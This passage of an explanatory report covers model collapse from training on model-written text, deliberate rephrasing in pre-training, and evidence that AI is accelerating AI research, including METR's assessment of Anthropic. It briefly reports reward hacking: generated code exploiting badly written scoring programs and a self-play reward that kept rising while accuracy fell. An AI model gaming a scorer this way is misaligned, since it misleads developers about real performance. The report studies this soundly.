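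Developers also need outside data to know when to stop. Chu and colleagues ended training when the average score on their benchmarks began to fall, and kept the last copy of the model from before the decline. R-Zero's majority-vote reward could keep rising while accuracy fell, so without a test with known answers, a developer would have no obvious reason to choose the model from the third round over the one from the fifth.

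So far, methods with more outside help have kept improving for longer. Self-Guided Self-Play ran for 200 rounds with a proof checker and theorems derived from human work, and SPADE stayed ahead through 400 steps with 15,000 documents. R-Zero, which comes closest to using no outside data, was the first to decline, though the rounds differ too much in size for an exact comparison.

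## Model-written text as training data: collapse and gains

In self-training and self-play, developers choose which model-written text to train on. Pre-training data from the web also contains a lot of model-written text that nobody selected. Researchers have warned since 2023 that training on it could make each generation of models worse than the last, an effect called model collapse. Yet developers add model-written text to pre-training data on purpose, because the right kind makes training faster.

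### How much of the web models have written

In July 2026, 10% of English-language web pages showed significant signs of AI authorship, according to Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026). The sample came from Common Crawl, a large public web archive that developers often use for training. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was over a third. But only 10–15% of pages carry a publication date, and Pew warns that these are not a random subset of the web. Pew's share was about 10% for .com addresses but roughly 1% for .edu and .gov, according to The Next Web (2026).

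*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) gives a higher figure, about one in four pages in August 2026, after correcting for detector errors. The estimate includes pages that AI edited as well as those it wrote entirely, which may explain part of the difference.

Other counts cover only new material. Dolezal and colleagues classified roughly 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025, according to FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026). The firm Graphite ran three detectors on 55,400 articles and found that mainly AI-generated articles have made up around half of new articles since early 2025, as reported in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

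All these figures count pages or sites rather than words, and developers discard much of what they collect, so the share in training data could be quite different.

### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

The simplest example of collapse uses a bell curve instead of a language model. Suppose a statistician measures the heights of 100 people and fits a bell curve to them by estimating their average and variance (a measure of spread). The statistician then throws the measurements away, draws 100 heights at random from the fitted curve, fits a new curve to those, and repeats the process.

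The standard estimate of the variance is the average squared distance between the samples and their own average. Samples always lie a little closer to their own average than to the true one, so this estimate is slightly too low. With n samples per round,

expected variance after t rounds = ((n − 1) / n)ᵗ × original variance

With 100 samples, the expected variance falls by 1% each round, to 37% of the original after 100 rounds. The median run keeps only about 13%, because a few runs in which the variance grows pull the average up. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that collapse should be defined by what happens in a single run rather than by the average over many, since a developer can train only one sequence of models.

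Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias, so the expected variance stays constant. But in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved that the variance still shrinks to zero in the long run, with probability 1, because the random changes multiply. If the variance falls by 10% in one round and rises by 10% in the next, 99% of it is left. The average also drifts, because each new curve is centred on the average of a random sample from the last one and nothing corrects the accumulated error. After many rounds, the curve is usually very narrow and centred away from the original average.

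When language models train on text written by earlier models, rare words and facts tend to disappear first. Suppose a word makes up one in a million tokens, and a model writes a million tokens to train its successor. The word will be missing from that text about 37% of the time. If the successor learned only the proportions in the text, it would never use the word, and neither would any later model. Real language models give every token at least a tiny probability, so the word could reappear, but it still becomes harder to recover. Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare material early collapse. In late collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually has much less variety.

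### The experiment behind the warning

Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles cut into blocks of 64 tokens. The fine-tuned model then generated the next 64 tokens after each block, which gave an artificial dataset as large as the original. The next model trained on this dataset and generated another, and so on for nine generations.

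The results are perplexities on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations trained on none of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original text, the models got only slightly worse, although they also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five.

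The decline is easier to see in the samples. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the original fine-tuned model wrote a muddled paragraph about churches, while the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Because much of the generated text was repetitive, the researchers tried penalising repetition, which roughly doubled the perplexity.

The experiment was a harsh test. The models wrote by searching for highly likely continuations, as Kim and Rush's translation teacher did, which probably removed unusual wording before the next model could learn it. Even so, the later generations predicted Wikipedia text much better than OPT-125m had before any fine-tuning. The experiment was unrealistic in that each new dataset replaced the previous one, whereas old web pages mostly stay online when new ones appear.

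### Replacing text and adding to it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared two ways of training on model-written text. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million weights, from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new dataset as large as the original. In one version, the next model trained only on the new stories. In the other, it trained on the original stories and all those generated so far.

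Over five rounds, replacing the data raised the loss for every model, while accumulating it left the loss the same or lower. Accumulation also means more training text, so the researchers ran a control in which the replaced dataset grew at the same rate. The models still got worse, but more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in TinyStories, so the experiment shows how well models preserve a starting dataset, whether or not humans wrote it.

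The reason is easiest to see with averages. Suppose an estimate from one batch of data misses the source of that batch by a squared error of e, on average. If every batch replaces the last, the misses add up. If the batches accumulate, batch number i makes up only 1/i of the pool. It therefore moves the estimate by only 1/i as much, which adds e/i² to the squared error:

replacing: e × (1 + 1 + 1 + …) = n × e after n rounds

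accumulating: e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which never exceeds about 1.64 × e

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a result of this kind for linear regression. When the datasets are entirely synthetic and grow each round, as in their control, the terms are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The sum of these terms grows without limit, but slowly, reaching only about 5.2 after 100 rounds.

Even with accumulation, the error rose slowly in a test with a model that generates pictures of faces, and details such as glasses disappeared.

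A developer may also be unable to train on the whole pool of data as it grows. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) studied this case by letting real and synthetic data accumulate but training each generation on a subset of fixed size. The models got worse gradually, whereas they declined rapidly when new data replaced the old.

### How much fresh human text is enough

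Accumulating data without new human text keeps the error from growing but cannot reduce it. If the first 100 people measured were unusually tall, every later sample comes from a curve centred too high, and adding millions of such samples never corrects the error. The web, however, also keeps gaining new human text, mixed with model-written text and mostly unlabelled.

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, worked out exactly when this is enough for a bell curve. In each round, a new batch joins the pool, with some samples from the real source and the rest from the latest fitted curve. The statistician can't tell them apart and fits the next curve to everything. If rₜ is the real share of batch t, and wₜ is the batch's share of the whole pool, the estimate converges on the truth exactly when

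r₁w₁ + r₂w₂ + r₃w₃ + … = ∞

On average, round t multiplies the existing error in the estimated mean by 1 − rₜwₜ, where rₜwₜ is the share of fresh real data that the round adds to the pool. The error shrinks to zero if the sum of these shares over all rounds is infinite, but part of it always remains if the sum is finite.

Suppose all batches are the same size and the first was entirely real. After round t the pool holds t + 1 batches, so wₜ = 1/(t + 1). If 10% of every new batch is real, the sum is

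0.1 × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …)

which grows without limit, so the estimate converges on the truth. Now suppose the real share falls as 1/t, from 10% in the first round to 5% in the second and 3.3% in the third. The sum is

0.1 × (1/(1×2) + 1/(2×3) + 1/(3×4) + …) = 0.1

| Rounds | Sum so far, constant 10% share | Sum so far, share falling as 1/t |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.099 |
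| 10,000 | 0.88 | 0.100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.34 | 0.100 |

With the falling share of real data, about 90% of the starting error is never corrected. The total amount of real data still grows without limit, but too slowly to outweigh the synthetic data that repeats the error. The error can eventually be corrected in full even if the real share falls to zero, as long as it falls slowly enough, for example in proportion to 1/log t.

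Convergence can also take impractically long. Turgeman and Tirer proved that if less than half of each batch is synthetic, the squared error in the mean falls about as fast as it would with real data alone, apart from a constant factor. Above half, it falls much more slowly. Halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data when 90% of each batch is synthetic, and about 10¹⁵ times as much at 99%.

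In simulations with 90% synthetic data, the error first rose by 25% and then began to fall. After a million samples, about 100,000 of them real, the estimate was about as accurate as one made from 100 real samples alone. Detecting and removing the synthetic samples would therefore have made the estimate far more accurate. An image-generating model showed broadly the same pattern. It improved on its starting quality whenever each round included some real images, but with a large synthetic share the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory does not predict.

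If a third to a half of new web material comes from AI, as estimates suggest, the web would be near the point where convergence starts to slow. The comparison is loose because language differs from a bell curve in relevant ways.

### What a bell curve cannot show

In these proofs, the real data comes from a bell curve and the model is also a bell curve, so a large enough sample would remove all the error. A language model also has systematic faults. It may overuse certain phrases or regularly get an obscure fact wrong, and it repeats these faults as it writes more text. The criterion does not cover such errors, which Shumailov and colleagues list separately from sampling errors.

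Two numbers, the mean and the variance, describe a bell curve, and a model can get both nearly right. Language contains millions of separate facts, names and phrases, many of which appear only a few times in the training data, so some can disappear while the average loss stays low.

Other differences make collapse seem less likely for language models. People choose which chatbot answers to publish, and often edit them. This selection can add information, as filtering by a verifier does, though people may also choose text that attracts clicks. Newer models generally write better text than older ones, whereas in the proofs the synthetic data improves only through real samples.

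The web also contains text from many models that learn from one another. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network, with arrows showing which model trains on which model's output. They prove, for linear regression and some broader statistical methods, that collapse depends on whether a model learns, even indirectly, from a source cut off from stable data. A model that trains only on its own output collapses, and so does a second model that learns from it, even if the second also has a stable source. A student that learns from a fixed teacher does not collapse, because the teacher counts as a stable source. This helps explain why distillation can work entirely on model-written answers.

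### Disagreement over the word "collapse"

Researchers disagree about how serious the danger is partly because they use the term "collapse" differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some researchers count any rise in loss as collapse, while others count only a rise that never ends. Others use the term to mean the loss of variety, the loss of rare material, or the appearance of text with no basis in the original data.

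Two groups disagreed about whether the same experiment showed model collapse. A face-generating model trained on a growing pool of real and synthetic images, and its error doubled by the fifth round before levelling off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the model had got worse, while Gerstgrasser's group said the model had avoided collapse because the error stopped growing. A developer would still consider a doubled error a serious failure, so it is more useful to know which quality declines, how far and how quickly than whether the decline counts as collapse.

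Schaeffer and colleagues think web text is unlikely to make future models useless. Several of them also worked on the experiments with accumulated data, so they are defending their own earlier conclusion. They point out that total collapse, in which a model can produce only one output, takes a number of rounds roughly proportional to the amount of data. For the web, that would be trillions of generations of models. But rare material can disappear much sooner, as the example of the one-in-a-million word shows. They agree that some of it will be lost, but say it is unclear how much or how fast.

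In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) used more realistic language models, two open OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights. They had each model generate a billion tokens, continued its pre-training on that text alone, and repeated the process twice. The table shows results when the models generated text without a prompt. The score is an average over six tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning, and perplexity is measured on the original pre-training text.

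| Rounds | 7B score | 7B perplexity | 13B score | 13B perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.9 | 11.0 | 65.3 | 9.6 |
| 1 | 59.5 | 11.3 | 64.5 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 58.9 | 11.7 | 64.2 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 58.6 | 11.8 | 63.6 | 10.2 |

Starting each text with a few words from the real training data did not prevent the decline. Filtering the texts by how predictable they were to the model did not produce an improvement either. Training on a billion tokens from the developers' own selected training text raised the 7B model's score to 60.6 and left the 13B model's at 65.3, so the training settings probably did not cause the decline. When GPT-4o compared the 7B model's texts with the original pre-training data, it rated the original higher 86% of the time in the first round and 98% in the third.

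Nakamura and colleagues call this collapse, but a loss of one or two points is much milder than output that degenerates into lists of jackrabbits. The extra training was also tiny compared with the trillions of tokens used in pre-training, so it could not erase much. More rounds might do more damage. The clearest finding is that the models gained nothing from their own unselected text. The researchers suggest that successful self-improvement depends on outside information that people supply, for example through their choice of prompts and filters.

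### Rewriting the web on purpose

Pre-training that deliberately uses synthetic text usually adds such information. In rephrasing, a model rewrites an existing web page in a clearer style or as questions and answers, so most of the facts come from the page. In the other common method, a model writes new textbook-style material from a topic or a few keywords, so the facts have to come from the model.

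Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, compared these methods by training more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion weights, on up to 200 billion tokens of text. Mistral 7B, a fairly small model, wrote the synthetic text for the main comparisons. The researchers measured each new model's loss on varied existing text, such as Wikipedia articles.

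| Training text | Result compared with ordinary web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased text alone | No faster |
| One third rephrased, two thirds web text | Same loss 5 to 10 times faster with larger amounts of data |
| Generated textbooks alone | Notably higher loss |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web text | Higher loss |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web text | Lower loss after about 20 billion tokens |

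When Kang and colleagues tried more proportions, the best share of rephrased text was usually around 30%. For textbooks, it was often below 5% in small training runs and rose with scale. The mixture may do better than either alone because web text contributes a wider vocabulary and rephrased text is cleaner and better organised. But a simple comparison of word frequencies did not explain the results, since ordinary web text was closest to the test text by that measure and still was not the best training data.

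Text rewritten by Llama 3 8B gave better results than text rewritten by the 3B version, but the 70B version did no better than the 8B, and did worse when the task was to imitate high-quality prose. This resembles the finding in distillation that the strongest teacher is not always the best one.

The comparison was with unfiltered web text, so some of the speed-up might have come from removing bad pages. The figure measures how quickly the new model learns and excludes the computing time spent on rewriting. The loss on existing text may undervalue textbooks. According to Kang and colleagues, the developers of Microsoft's Phi-4 reported that this kind of data especially helps reasoning, but acknowledged a greater risk of made-up facts.

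Kang and colleagues consider the evidence on collapse mixed. Training on rephrased text did no visible damage, but training on model-written textbooks raised the loss much as the theory of collapse predicts. They tested only one generation of training on model-written text, so the results can't show what would happen if later models rewrote the rewritten pages.

### Stretching a limited supply of good text

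DatologyAI reports larger gains from its own rephrasing method, BeyondWeb. In *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025), an 8-billion-weight model needed 23 billion tokens of BeyondWeb data to match the score it reached with 180 billion tokens of web text. That is 7.7 times faster, but the web text had received very little cleaning. Training was 2.7 times faster than with Nemotron-Synth, a strong synthetic dataset from NVIDIA. DatologyAI has a commercial interest in these results because BeyondWeb is part of the data preparation product it sells to AI developers.

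Its more informative experiment tested what to do when good text runs out. The company trained models with 1 billion weights on 20 billion tokens each and averaged their scores on 14 tests.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| 20 billion different tokens of web text | 46.2% |
| 10 billion tokens of web text, used twice | 45.5% |
| 10 billion tokens of web text and 10 billion of model-written continuations | 46.2% |
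| BeyondWeb | 50.4% |

Model-written continuations of existing pages made up for the missing text but did no better than the full original text. Summaries did slightly better, at 46.7%, perhaps because they contain more information per token. BeyondWeb's lead suggests that careful rewriting can help more than adding more ordinary pages. However, the model that wrote the continuations had trained on far more than 20 billion tokens, and any model used for rewriting may also add knowledge from its own training, so part of the improvement could be a form of distillation.

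Style explains another part. People mostly use language models by talking to them, but conversation makes up less than 3% of web text, and rewriting can supply more of it. However, when DatologyAI increased the share of natural conversation in the training data, scores improved only modestly and the benefit soon levelled off.

The practice has spread to leading models. DatologyAI lists Kimi K2, Qwen2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers have reported substantial use of rephrased text or meaningful gains from it.

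### The remaining supply and the state of released models

Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that about 1,000 trillion tokens of text are available for training. Meta trained the first Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, which is 1.5% of that estimate. Two more tenfold increases would exceed it. According to DatologyAI, training runs are already beginning to need more high-quality web text than exists. Rephrasing eases this shortage by getting more use out of good pages, but it does not reveal facts that nobody has written down.

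Released models show no sign of the collapse seen in the most extreme experiments. Turgeman and Tirer note that generative models have continued to improve dramatically, even though uncurated web data is still common in training. But better filtering, more computing power and reinforcement learning could hide some damage caused by model-written text. None of the studies described here compares a leading model with a copy trained on the same crawl with the AI-written pages removed, so the size of any damage is unknown.

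Any damage probably affects rare facts, small languages and unusual styles, which count for little in an average test score. Changes in the web are easier to measure. Dolezal and colleagues found evidence that the growth of AI text has made online writing more uniform in meaning and more positive in tone. A model trained on such text could also produce more uniform text, even if its benchmark scores keep rising.

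Developers can keep copies of the web from before late 2022, and Schaeffer and colleagues say that leading companies already have them. But those copies contain nothing about later events. For newer facts, developers need recent pages by people who observed or checked them, and they increasingly have to separate those pages from model-written ones.

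## Models that help to build their successors

The quality of a new model depends on more than its training data. Developers also write the training code, design the network, invent training methods and run experiments to find out which ideas work. Models now do part of this work, so a better model can speed up the development of the next one.

In the other loops, the model changes but the training procedure stays the same. R-Zero's solver may get better at maths, but its fourth round of training uses the same rewards and filters as its first. Improving the procedure itself benefits every model later trained with it. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) distinguish these cases using an existing scale. Weak self-improvement raises performance within a fixed method, with diminishing returns, while strong self-improvement makes a system better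 at improving. They judge that no deployed system has convincingly achieved the strong form.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) is a small, well-measured example of a model improving the training of its successors. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program to score the results. Gemini models read some of the best versions so far and propose changes to the code. The scoring program runs each new version, and AlphaEvolve keeps the promising ones for the models to build on.

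One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to speed up the training of Gemini itself. Training consists largely of multiplying huge grids of numbers. A chip has to split these grids into blocks, and the best way to split them depends on their shape. AlphaEvolve searched for a splitting rule that minimised the running time. The rule it found made one important operation 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, so this operation had probably taken up only about a twentieth of the training time.

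Google can reuse the faster code for later models, and a later Gemini can run AlphaEvolve. But a 1% saving has little effect on its own, since it would take about 69 of them in succession to halve the training time. People also chose the task and wrote the scoring program. Running time suits this method because a computer can measure it quickly, although generated code can still exploit a badly written scoring program, as models do with other verifiers. Experimental agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine go further by rewriting the software around their own model, but Zhang and colleagues note that these agents also rely on external benchmarks to show which changes help.

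### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Measuring the combined effect of such help requires access to an AI company's internal information. METR, a California non-profit that tests AI models, had this access at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

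The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may therefore have been faster than its own models' scores indicated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

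Part of the acceleration shows only in unreleased models, so outsiders cannot see it. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could be read as showing one jump, with Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace of progress.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind this guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details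 of possible bottlenecks.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, and it criticised the company in a second report published the same day. Anthropic had said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less sure in a private version, where it called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

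### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration must be plausibly due to AI doing the research rather than to more computing power or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

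Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, the company said that it had met it, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's figures suggest that observed progress may still be below the threshold. If AI caused 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to only about 1.7. The policy also compares progress with the fastest earlier rate, while METR used the average over 19 months. But METR's estimate is so uncertain that observed progress could be on either side of the threshold.

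### Google DeepMind's report

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company saw no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

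Late in November, The News International published an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. This doesn't necessarily contradict the October report. If improvements are getting harder to find, AI may do much of the work while progress only keeps its earlier pace. The situation may also have changed between the two statements. Kavukcuoglu's remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend, though, because it was a general judgement.

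The two companies' results are hard to compare because they come from different indices. A set of benchmarks with many hard tasks may show an acceleration that an easier set misses, since models cannot score above 100% on tasks they have already mastered. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's benchmarks are running into this limit too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, reports that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. An outside team also examined Anthropic's data, whereas Google assessed itself.

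Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026. At Google, people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes. The two figures are compatible, because a model can write most of the code while a person directs nearly every change. Neither figure translates directly into faster research. If a researcher spends half their time on tasks other than coding, even instant coding can at most double their output.

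Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how they divide their computing power, and how well people oversee AI agents. Common definitions would make comparisons easier, but the share of work AI does would still not show how much faster the work gets done.

### When progress speeds itself up

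A single doubling of speed doesn't mean that progress will keep accelerating. Suppose AI does nearly all the research, and a company doubles the efficiency of its models. It can then run twice as many copies on the same chips, which gives it twice the research effort. But the easiest improvements are gone, so the next doubling of efficiency takes more effort. If each doubling needs k times as much effort as the one before, and the first takes 12 months, then

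time for doubling number n = 12 × (k / 2)ⁿ⁻¹ months

| Effort needed, compared with the previous doubling | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12 months | 9 months | 6.8 months | 5.1 months |
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 3 times | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months | 40.5 months |

Progress speeds up only if each doubling needs less than twice the effort of the one before. If each needs 1.5 times the effort, the formula gives an unlimited number of doublings within four years. That is impossible in practice, because experiments and training runs take time and efficiency must have some limit.

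The strength of the feedback depends heavily on the assumption that AI does nearly all the research. If AI supplies 20% of the effort and people supply the rest, doubling the AI's contribution raises the total by only 20%. The feedback is therefore weak at first and grows stronger as models do more of the work.

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period. But the redactions cover much of its evidence on bottlenecks, and a year of faster progress is too short to show how quickly the effort per doubling is rising.

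### Computing power for experiments

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and running more copies of an AI researcher does not supply them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this by Ryan Greenblatt:

rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Labour here includes work by people and by AI. If labour doubles and computing power stays fixed, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. The next doubling is then faster than the last only if it needs less than about 1.46 times the effort. In the previous example it needs 1.5 times the effort, so it would take about 12.3 months instead of 9, slightly longer than the last doubling. More efficient models may also reduce the computing power some experiments need, which would restore part of the acceleration.

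The formula assumes that enough labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. Choosing experiments better can partly make up for one. But if an idea has to be tested on a large model and all the chips are busy, adding researchers won't produce the answer sooner.

Cotra used a similar model to estimate how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. Models improve through better methods and more computing power in training. If each supplied half of the earlier progress, and computing power kept growing at the same rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. If methods supplied two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allowed for methods improving two to three times as fast. She gave labour and experiments equal weight, so labour would have to increase by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Because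 faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, she settled on roughly ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, but such reports are weak evidence. METR (2026) earlier gave little weight to a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration AI caused. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments. By his formula, making methods improve 2.5 times as fast takes 5.3 times the labour if research computing stays on its old path, but only 2.5 times if research computing rises by the same factor. Counting this extra computing power, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%, compared with METR's guess of about 80%. METR ruled out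 faster growth in training computing, but computing for experiments could still have grown faster.

Published spending figures cannot settle the disagreement. Josh You writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, but that total includes the cost of serving customers. Tadepalli's argument also requires research computing to have grown faster than before. Steady fourfold annual growth would not explain an acceleration, because the earlier pace already depended on it.

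If AI labour alone drives the acceleration in AI research, a company can continue it on its existing chips. But if experiments need a matching increase in computing power, the loop's speed also depends on chip factories, power supplies and money, which is why Tadepalli favours rules that limit computing power for research.

### Choosing what to study

Someone also has to decide which experiments get computing time. An engineer can check within minutes whether new code runs faster and gives the same results, but it may take months to learn whether a research question was worth asking. Even then, nobody knows what the same computing time would have produced on a different question. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for learning good judgement are valid cues and prompt, clear feedback, and both are largely missing here.

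Small experiments can also give misleading results. In Kang and colleagues' tests, the best share of model-written textbooks in pre-training data rose with scale. A model rewarded for results in small runs would have learned to use too few textbooks in large ones. Rewarding it for results at full scale would give it very few attempts to learn from, each of them expensive.

Chen and colleagues distinguish the difficulty of checking whether a research result is sound from that of choosing which results are worth pursuing. Better verifiers could make checking easier, but the choice of goal comes first, and a verifier for that goal cannot show whether a different one would have been better. For example, a model told to speed up an operation could succeed while a new network design made that operation unnecessary.

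There is little evidence that models can make such choices well. Chen and colleagues found 139 papers on automated research, but the systems in those papers often produce fluent write-ups whose claims are hard to audit. Some systems get better results from one project to the next without building up any knowledge of method. The 139 papers may not include the most advanced work, since AI companies publish only part of what they do.

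Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR, which had a closer view, found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that this could change soon. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend in Anthropic's data and forecast that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027. His forecast assumes that the skills Claude still lacks will improve as steadily as those that are easier to test.
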